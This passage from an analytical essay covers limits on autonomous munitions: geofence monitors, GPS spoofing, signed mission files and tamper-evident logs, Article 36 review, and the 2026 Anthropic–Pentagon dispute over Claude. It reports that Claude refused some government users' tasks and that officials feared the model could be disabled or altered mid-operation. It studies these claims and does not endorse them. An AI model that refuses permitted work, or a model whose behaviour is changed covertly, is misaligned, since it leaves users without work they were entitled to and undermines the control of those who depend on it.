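A geofence suits a monitor because it limits something the machine can measure. Hobbs and colleagues write limits as quantities that must never fall below zero. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, the quantity is the distance between them minus 30. For a munition, it could be the distance to the edge of the search area.

Even a geofence depends on sensors. An enemy who transmits false satellite navigation signals might make a munition over the village calculate that it is still inside the geofence. Designers can program the munition to compare its satellite position with a separate estimate from motion sensors and abort if the two disagree.

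A "no civilians" rule also sets a numerical limit, zero, but no instrument measures the number of civilians near a target. The monitor would have to estimate it from images with recognition software, the kind of program that engineers could not fully check in the first place. If the monitor and the weapon used the same software, they would miss the same people.

A different kind of sensor helps only if it detects people whom the camera misses. Suppose the camera's software overlooks 50 of 1,000 civilians, and a heat sensor overlooks 5 per cent of people. If the mistakes were unrelated, the heat sensor would miss only two or three of those 50. But if most of the 50 were under trees that also hid their heat, it might miss 30. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how different algorithms or kinds of sensor can reduce such shared faults in learned systems, and it applies the monitor design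 to perception itself.

Planners can also turn a rule about people into a boundary on a map, as they did in the valley with the 350-metre band around each house. A monitor could enforce that band reliably, but someone would still have to check before each flight that the villagers were likely to be at home.

### When the state holds the keys

If a government wants its munitions to search for four hours instead of one, its headquarters can sign a new cap, and every munition will accept it as genuine. The table compares how the mechanisms would perform against a unit, an enemy and the owning state.

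| Mechanism | Careless or unauthorised change by a unit | Capture by an enemy | Deliberate decision by the owning state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mission files | Strong if the unit does not hold the keys | Stop new missions until the enemy replaces the electronics | No protection, since the state signs a new file |
| Two-person authorisation | Good if both people really check | Little protection | Weak if both answer to the same superior |
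| Code lock that disables the weapon | Strong | Strong, but expensive for cheap munitions | No protection |
| Independent fuze features | Prevent accidents, not bad orders | Little protection | No protection |
| Geofence on a separate monitor | Strong if the crew cannot switch it off | Some delay | Delay if engineers must alter each weapon |
| Limit trained into a neural network | Uncertain in new surroundings | Some added cost | Weak |
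| Tamper-evident log | Identifies who made the change | Little protection | Evidence, if an outsider holds a copy |

A limit built into a part delays the state longer than a written cap, which can be replaced in minutes by signing a new one. Suppose an army has 5,000 munitions with batteries that last only an hour, and a technician needs two hours to fit a larger battery. Fifty technicians working ten hours a day would need 20 days. Mine rules that require a battery to run down also rely on a physical part to enforce the limit. However, new munitions could be built with larger batteries, and a small battery would also stop a crew from waiting for a target to leave a crowded market.

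A state can also require more people to approve a change. It could split the key for raising a cap among five officials and require three of them to sign, including one outside the chain of command. A determined government could still replace the officials or order new software that needs only one signature, but it would have to involve engineers and administrators, any of whom might object, resign or tell somebody.

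Records make a change harder to hide. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The owner could recompute the whole log, so somebody else needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. A munition destroys its onboard log when it explodes, so the launcher must keep the signed mission file and whatever data the munition sent back.

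Such a log would not stop a headquarters from loosening a value, but it could show investigators who approved the change and when.

### What outsiders could verify

States have sometimes helped rivals protect their weapons against unauthorised use. According to Bellovin, the United States offered details of its nuclear locks to other nuclear powers and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. Governments share an interest in preventing theft and unauthorised launches, but they have less reason to accept a device that restricts their own decisions.

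Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium of states to set standards for testing AI weapons. The consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but each government's own staff would test its weapons. This arrangement would protect military secrets and might expose poor engineering. It would be a weak check on a government that intended to loosen a limit, because the testers would work for that government.

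Foreign inspectors with access to the weapons could do more, because they could compare the fingerprint of the software in a munition with one that the government had registered. If the government had altered a tenth of its 5,000 munitions, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. That figure assumes the inspectors could choose from the whole stock, and the government could load different software the day after they left. A government at war would be unlikely to let them back in.

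A government could also give an outside body the fingerprint of each mission file before launch, without revealing the file. After a disputed strike, it could produce the file and prove that nobody had altered it since. But it could refuse to produce the file, or could have submitted the fingerprint of a false one. Investigators would need other evidence to expose a false file, such as a munition that struck outside the area specified in it.

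## Who may change a limit, and who answers for it

A log can show that a headquarters signed a new cap on flight time, but not whether it had the right to do so. That right could belong to the unit commander, a higher command, the defence ministry or the legislature. The software supplier may also claim a say.

The unit commander usually knows the area best. She can see that a market has filled up and end a search within seconds. She knows less about how the weapon performed in tests, and may not know what settings a neighbouring unit is using. A higher command can see both units' flights and has analysts to estimate casualties, but it is not always more careful. In Gaza, the military leadership raised the casualty threshold, while some lower-ranking officers kept stricter standards.

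A defence ministry's testers and lawyers can examine a weapon long before anyone uses it, though they cannot know who will be in the area during a particular mission. The ministry can also change its own policy quickly. A legislature acts more slowly and more publicly. It cannot sensibly set the flight time for one mission, but it can require tests, approvals and reports that a minister may not drop alone.

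### Legal review under Article 36

Legal review is one way the commander learns what the ministry knows about the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Article 36 binds the Protocol's 174 parties, but many of them probably ignore it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but do carry out reviews. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy and that Article 36 is not customary law.

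Buchan thinks states outside the Protocol must still check a weapon against humanitarian law before fielding it, because every state must ensure respect for that law. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which requires reviews to begin while the weapon is still under study and to cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

The article also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as a weapon because it detects and intercepts rockets in one continuous process. Lavender and Gospel only propose targets, but he counts them as means of warfare because they feed directly into attacks. Software that helps a ship navigate would not count. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its reviews may miss software that recommends targets.

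Article 36 does not specify who must do the review. A standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser may do it. Buchan doubts that commanders could review complicated AI, since they would need test data, technical experts and knowledge of several branches of law. A state may not simply accept the manufacturer's opinion that a weapon is lawful, because the manufacturer may exaggerate the weapon's accuracy and the buyer may combine it with equipment the manufacturer never considered.

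Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can approve it with conditions, which armed forces can write into their rules of engagement. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that, in tests, tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist based on those results.

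Some conditions come from the law rather than tests. Buchan says reviewers should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures or unoccupied vehicles, because using it against people would cause unnecessary suffering. Better sensors might justify a higher speed limit for an autonomous vehicle, but they would not remove this condition.

### When a change needs a new review

Under Buchan's test, a weapon that has passed its review becomes "new" again if somebody makes a material change to it. A state must repeat the review if engineers alter software that defends its own computer networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks, but not if they make a drone lighter to save fuel.

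Together, the conditions and the idea of material change suggest that commanders may change a setting within the range that the reviewers examined, but that changing the range itself requires a new review. Buchan does not put the rule in these words.

Suppose reviewers approved the munitions in the valley for use against one type of military radar, on flights of up to 90 minutes over thinly populated areas. Headquarters then set its own flight limit of one hour.

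| Change | Position relative to the reviewed range | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the flight from 40 to 30 minutes | Inside | Launch crew |
| Lengthen it to 55 minutes | Inside, but with a new casualty estimate | Mission commander |
| Lengthen it to 75 minutes | Inside, but above the cap | Headquarters |
| Lengthen it to two hours | Outside | Reviewers first, then headquarters |
| Search for trucks in a city | Outside | Reviewers first, then headquarters |
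| Install new signal-matching software with the same settings | Unknown until someone tests it | Testers, then reviewers if the results have changed |

An attack inside the range can still be unlawful. A 55-minute flight, for example, could end when farmers are in the fields, and the commander would have to judge that herself.

The range also has to record which combinations the testers tried. Suppose they drove the machine-gun vehicle at up to 60 kilometres an hour on dry ground and up to 20 in rain. If the review says only "up to 60 kilometres an hour, in dry or wet weather", a commander could drive it at 60 in rain and stay within the recorded range, even though nobody has tested it at that speed in rain.

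States and scholars disagree about how often to repeat a review. Buchan rejects the idea that AI weapons need continuous review while in service, but Australia's official guide extends review over an autonomous weapon's whole life. Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review, which seems to cover more than the material changes Buchan describes.

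For ordinary equipment, Buchan's approach saves lawyers from reviewing every minor change. It works less well for software that learns from data, because engineers often cannot tell whether a change is material until they have tested it. A reasonable compromise would be to test every update and require legal review when the results fall outside the approved range. Directive 3000.09 already requires repeat tests after software changes.

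A weapon that keeps learning during a mission could move outside the range without anyone changing a setting. Buchan says reviewers may have to confine unpredictable systems to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout, and may have to reject the weapon if those limits are not enough. A change in the law can also reopen the review of a weapon that has not changed. If a state joined a treaty that restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, it would have to review every autonomous weapon it owned again.

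The rule is easy to abuse. A ministry that wanted freedom could describe the expected use as "all land operations", which would leave hardly any setting outside it. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders could not check whether the tests covered such a broad use. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring the ministry to show an independent tester the evidence for every part of that use.

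### Anthropic's two restrictions

A buyer may not rely on a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, instead told the Pentagon that it thought its model Claude was not reliable enough for some uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open.

The fullest account of the facts is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version for national security work, Claude Gov, whose terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the contract to rely on, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the terms technically.

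The Pentagon accepted this at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, it asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei wrote that autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

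On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later held it against the government that these threats were inconsistent, since the company could not be both a danger to national security and essential.

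Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that second ban.

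Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first applied to an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

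### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
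| Early decision | Lin ruled for Anthropic, 26 March | Judges refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first.

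The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that. She found that Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and publicly defended its refusal, and that this did not make it an adversary. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

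The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April, during a war, they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital technology against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June.

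Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He relied more on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery than on what the company could do afterward. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way. The majority thought the restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. It rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

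Lin had described the incidents differently. The refusals the government kept citing occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised questions with another contractor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon, but they better support the concern that a buyer cannot be certain a model trained to refuse some requests will carry out every lawful task.

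In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not decided, so the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

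OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but a competitor's angry description is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. It would be more useful to compare whether OpenAI's safeguards stay the same when Pentagon policy changes. A clause that forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids would satisfy the "all lawful uses" demand, and the Pentagon could loosen part of it by rewriting the policy. Anthropic's two restrictions did not depend on Pentagon policy.

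### Elected governments and private suppliers

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government that uses force badly, but not a company's chief executive. The argument is strongest in the middle of a battle. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to phone the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its restrictions. Such a call would have given a private company a role that rules of engagement reserve for named commanders, and a ship's crew with a minute to stop a missile could not wait for the company to answer. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use.

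Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a narrower argument for the government. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case.

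Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful even if the model is not reliable enough for it. The company had trained and tested Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail. An engine maker can similarly refuse to certify its engine above a certain temperature without taking over the air force's command decisions. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare resembled the conditions that Article 36 reviewers attach when a weapon tests poorly.

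The reliability argument will weaken as models improve. It never fully applied to surveillance, because Anthropic objected to the use itself as much as to Claude's mistakes. Anthropic also said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. That is a good reason for a company not to sell, but a weaker reason for it to decide case by case how customers may use what they have bought.

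The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If a supplier states its restrictions before the sale, the government can test the product, accept the terms or buy elsewhere. The danger to operations comes from a supplier that can change the product, or what it permits the product to be used for, after soldiers depend on it. A contract could rule out both kinds of change while leaving the original restrictions in place.

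Suppliers' restrictions are also weak protection for civilians. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so one company's refusal affected which model it used more than what it could do. Congress was not much better as a check. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask for more. A duty to notify lawmakers when a ministry loosens a weapon's limits will help only if somebody reads the notices and can delay the change.

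### Responsibility for a changed setting

Suppose headquarters lengthens the munition's flight in the valley to two hours without asking for a new casualty estimate. The munition finds the radar after sunrise and dives on it, killing five farmers in the next field. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats whether the state has broken the law in such a case and whether any person has committed a crime as separate questions.

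The state answers for the conduct of all its agents, whether the fault lay with a general or a technician, and even if no one has been convicted. Someone must still show that the deaths resulted from a breach, since civilians can die in a lawful attack. Here the breach would probably be the failure to take precautions, because it was feasible to check when the farmers start work.

A conviction is much harder to obtain. Bo and colleagues explain that individuals could face prosecution if they intended to attack protected people, or knew that the civilian harm would be excessive. An officer who lengthened the flight knowing that the fields would be crowded might meet that test, but one who never thought about the farmers probably would not. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. Careless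 changes to routine settings are among the likelier causes of an unlawful attack, but for these reasons they are also among the least likely to lead to prison. An army can still discipline the officer.

Commanders can also answer for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. If the subordinate was merely careless, however, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The launch crew would normally have the best defence, since they received a properly signed file and knew nothing about the farmers' hours. They would lose that defence if the data link showed them people in the field and they did not abort.

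Developers' liability is the least certain. An engineer who deliberately built a target profile to match ambulances could share in the crime of whoever used it, but Bo and colleagues find it unclear when less deliberate acts by designers would count as taking part. A developer's warning can matter more than its liability. If a supplier has told a ministry in writing that its software is unreliable for a certain use, as Amodei told the Pentagon about Claude, an official who goes ahead will struggle to claim later that the failure was unforeseeable.

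A written range from the legal review would help investigators here. If the munition failed on a 50-minute flight over open country, they would look first at the tests and the reviewers. After a two-hour flight, they would ask who exceeded the 90 minutes the reviewers had approved. Digital logs could identify that person, although Bo and colleagues warn that AI's opacity may make it hard to establish why the weapon struck what it did.

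The hardest cases would involve several small changes. One officer widens the search area, another adds 15 minutes to the search, and a third lowers the match score that the munition needs before it dives. Each change may be reasonable alone, and each officer may be unaware of the other two changes. Armies could prevent this by requiring one named officer to approve the combined settings before launch, and by giving that officer the authority to refuse them and enough time to read them.
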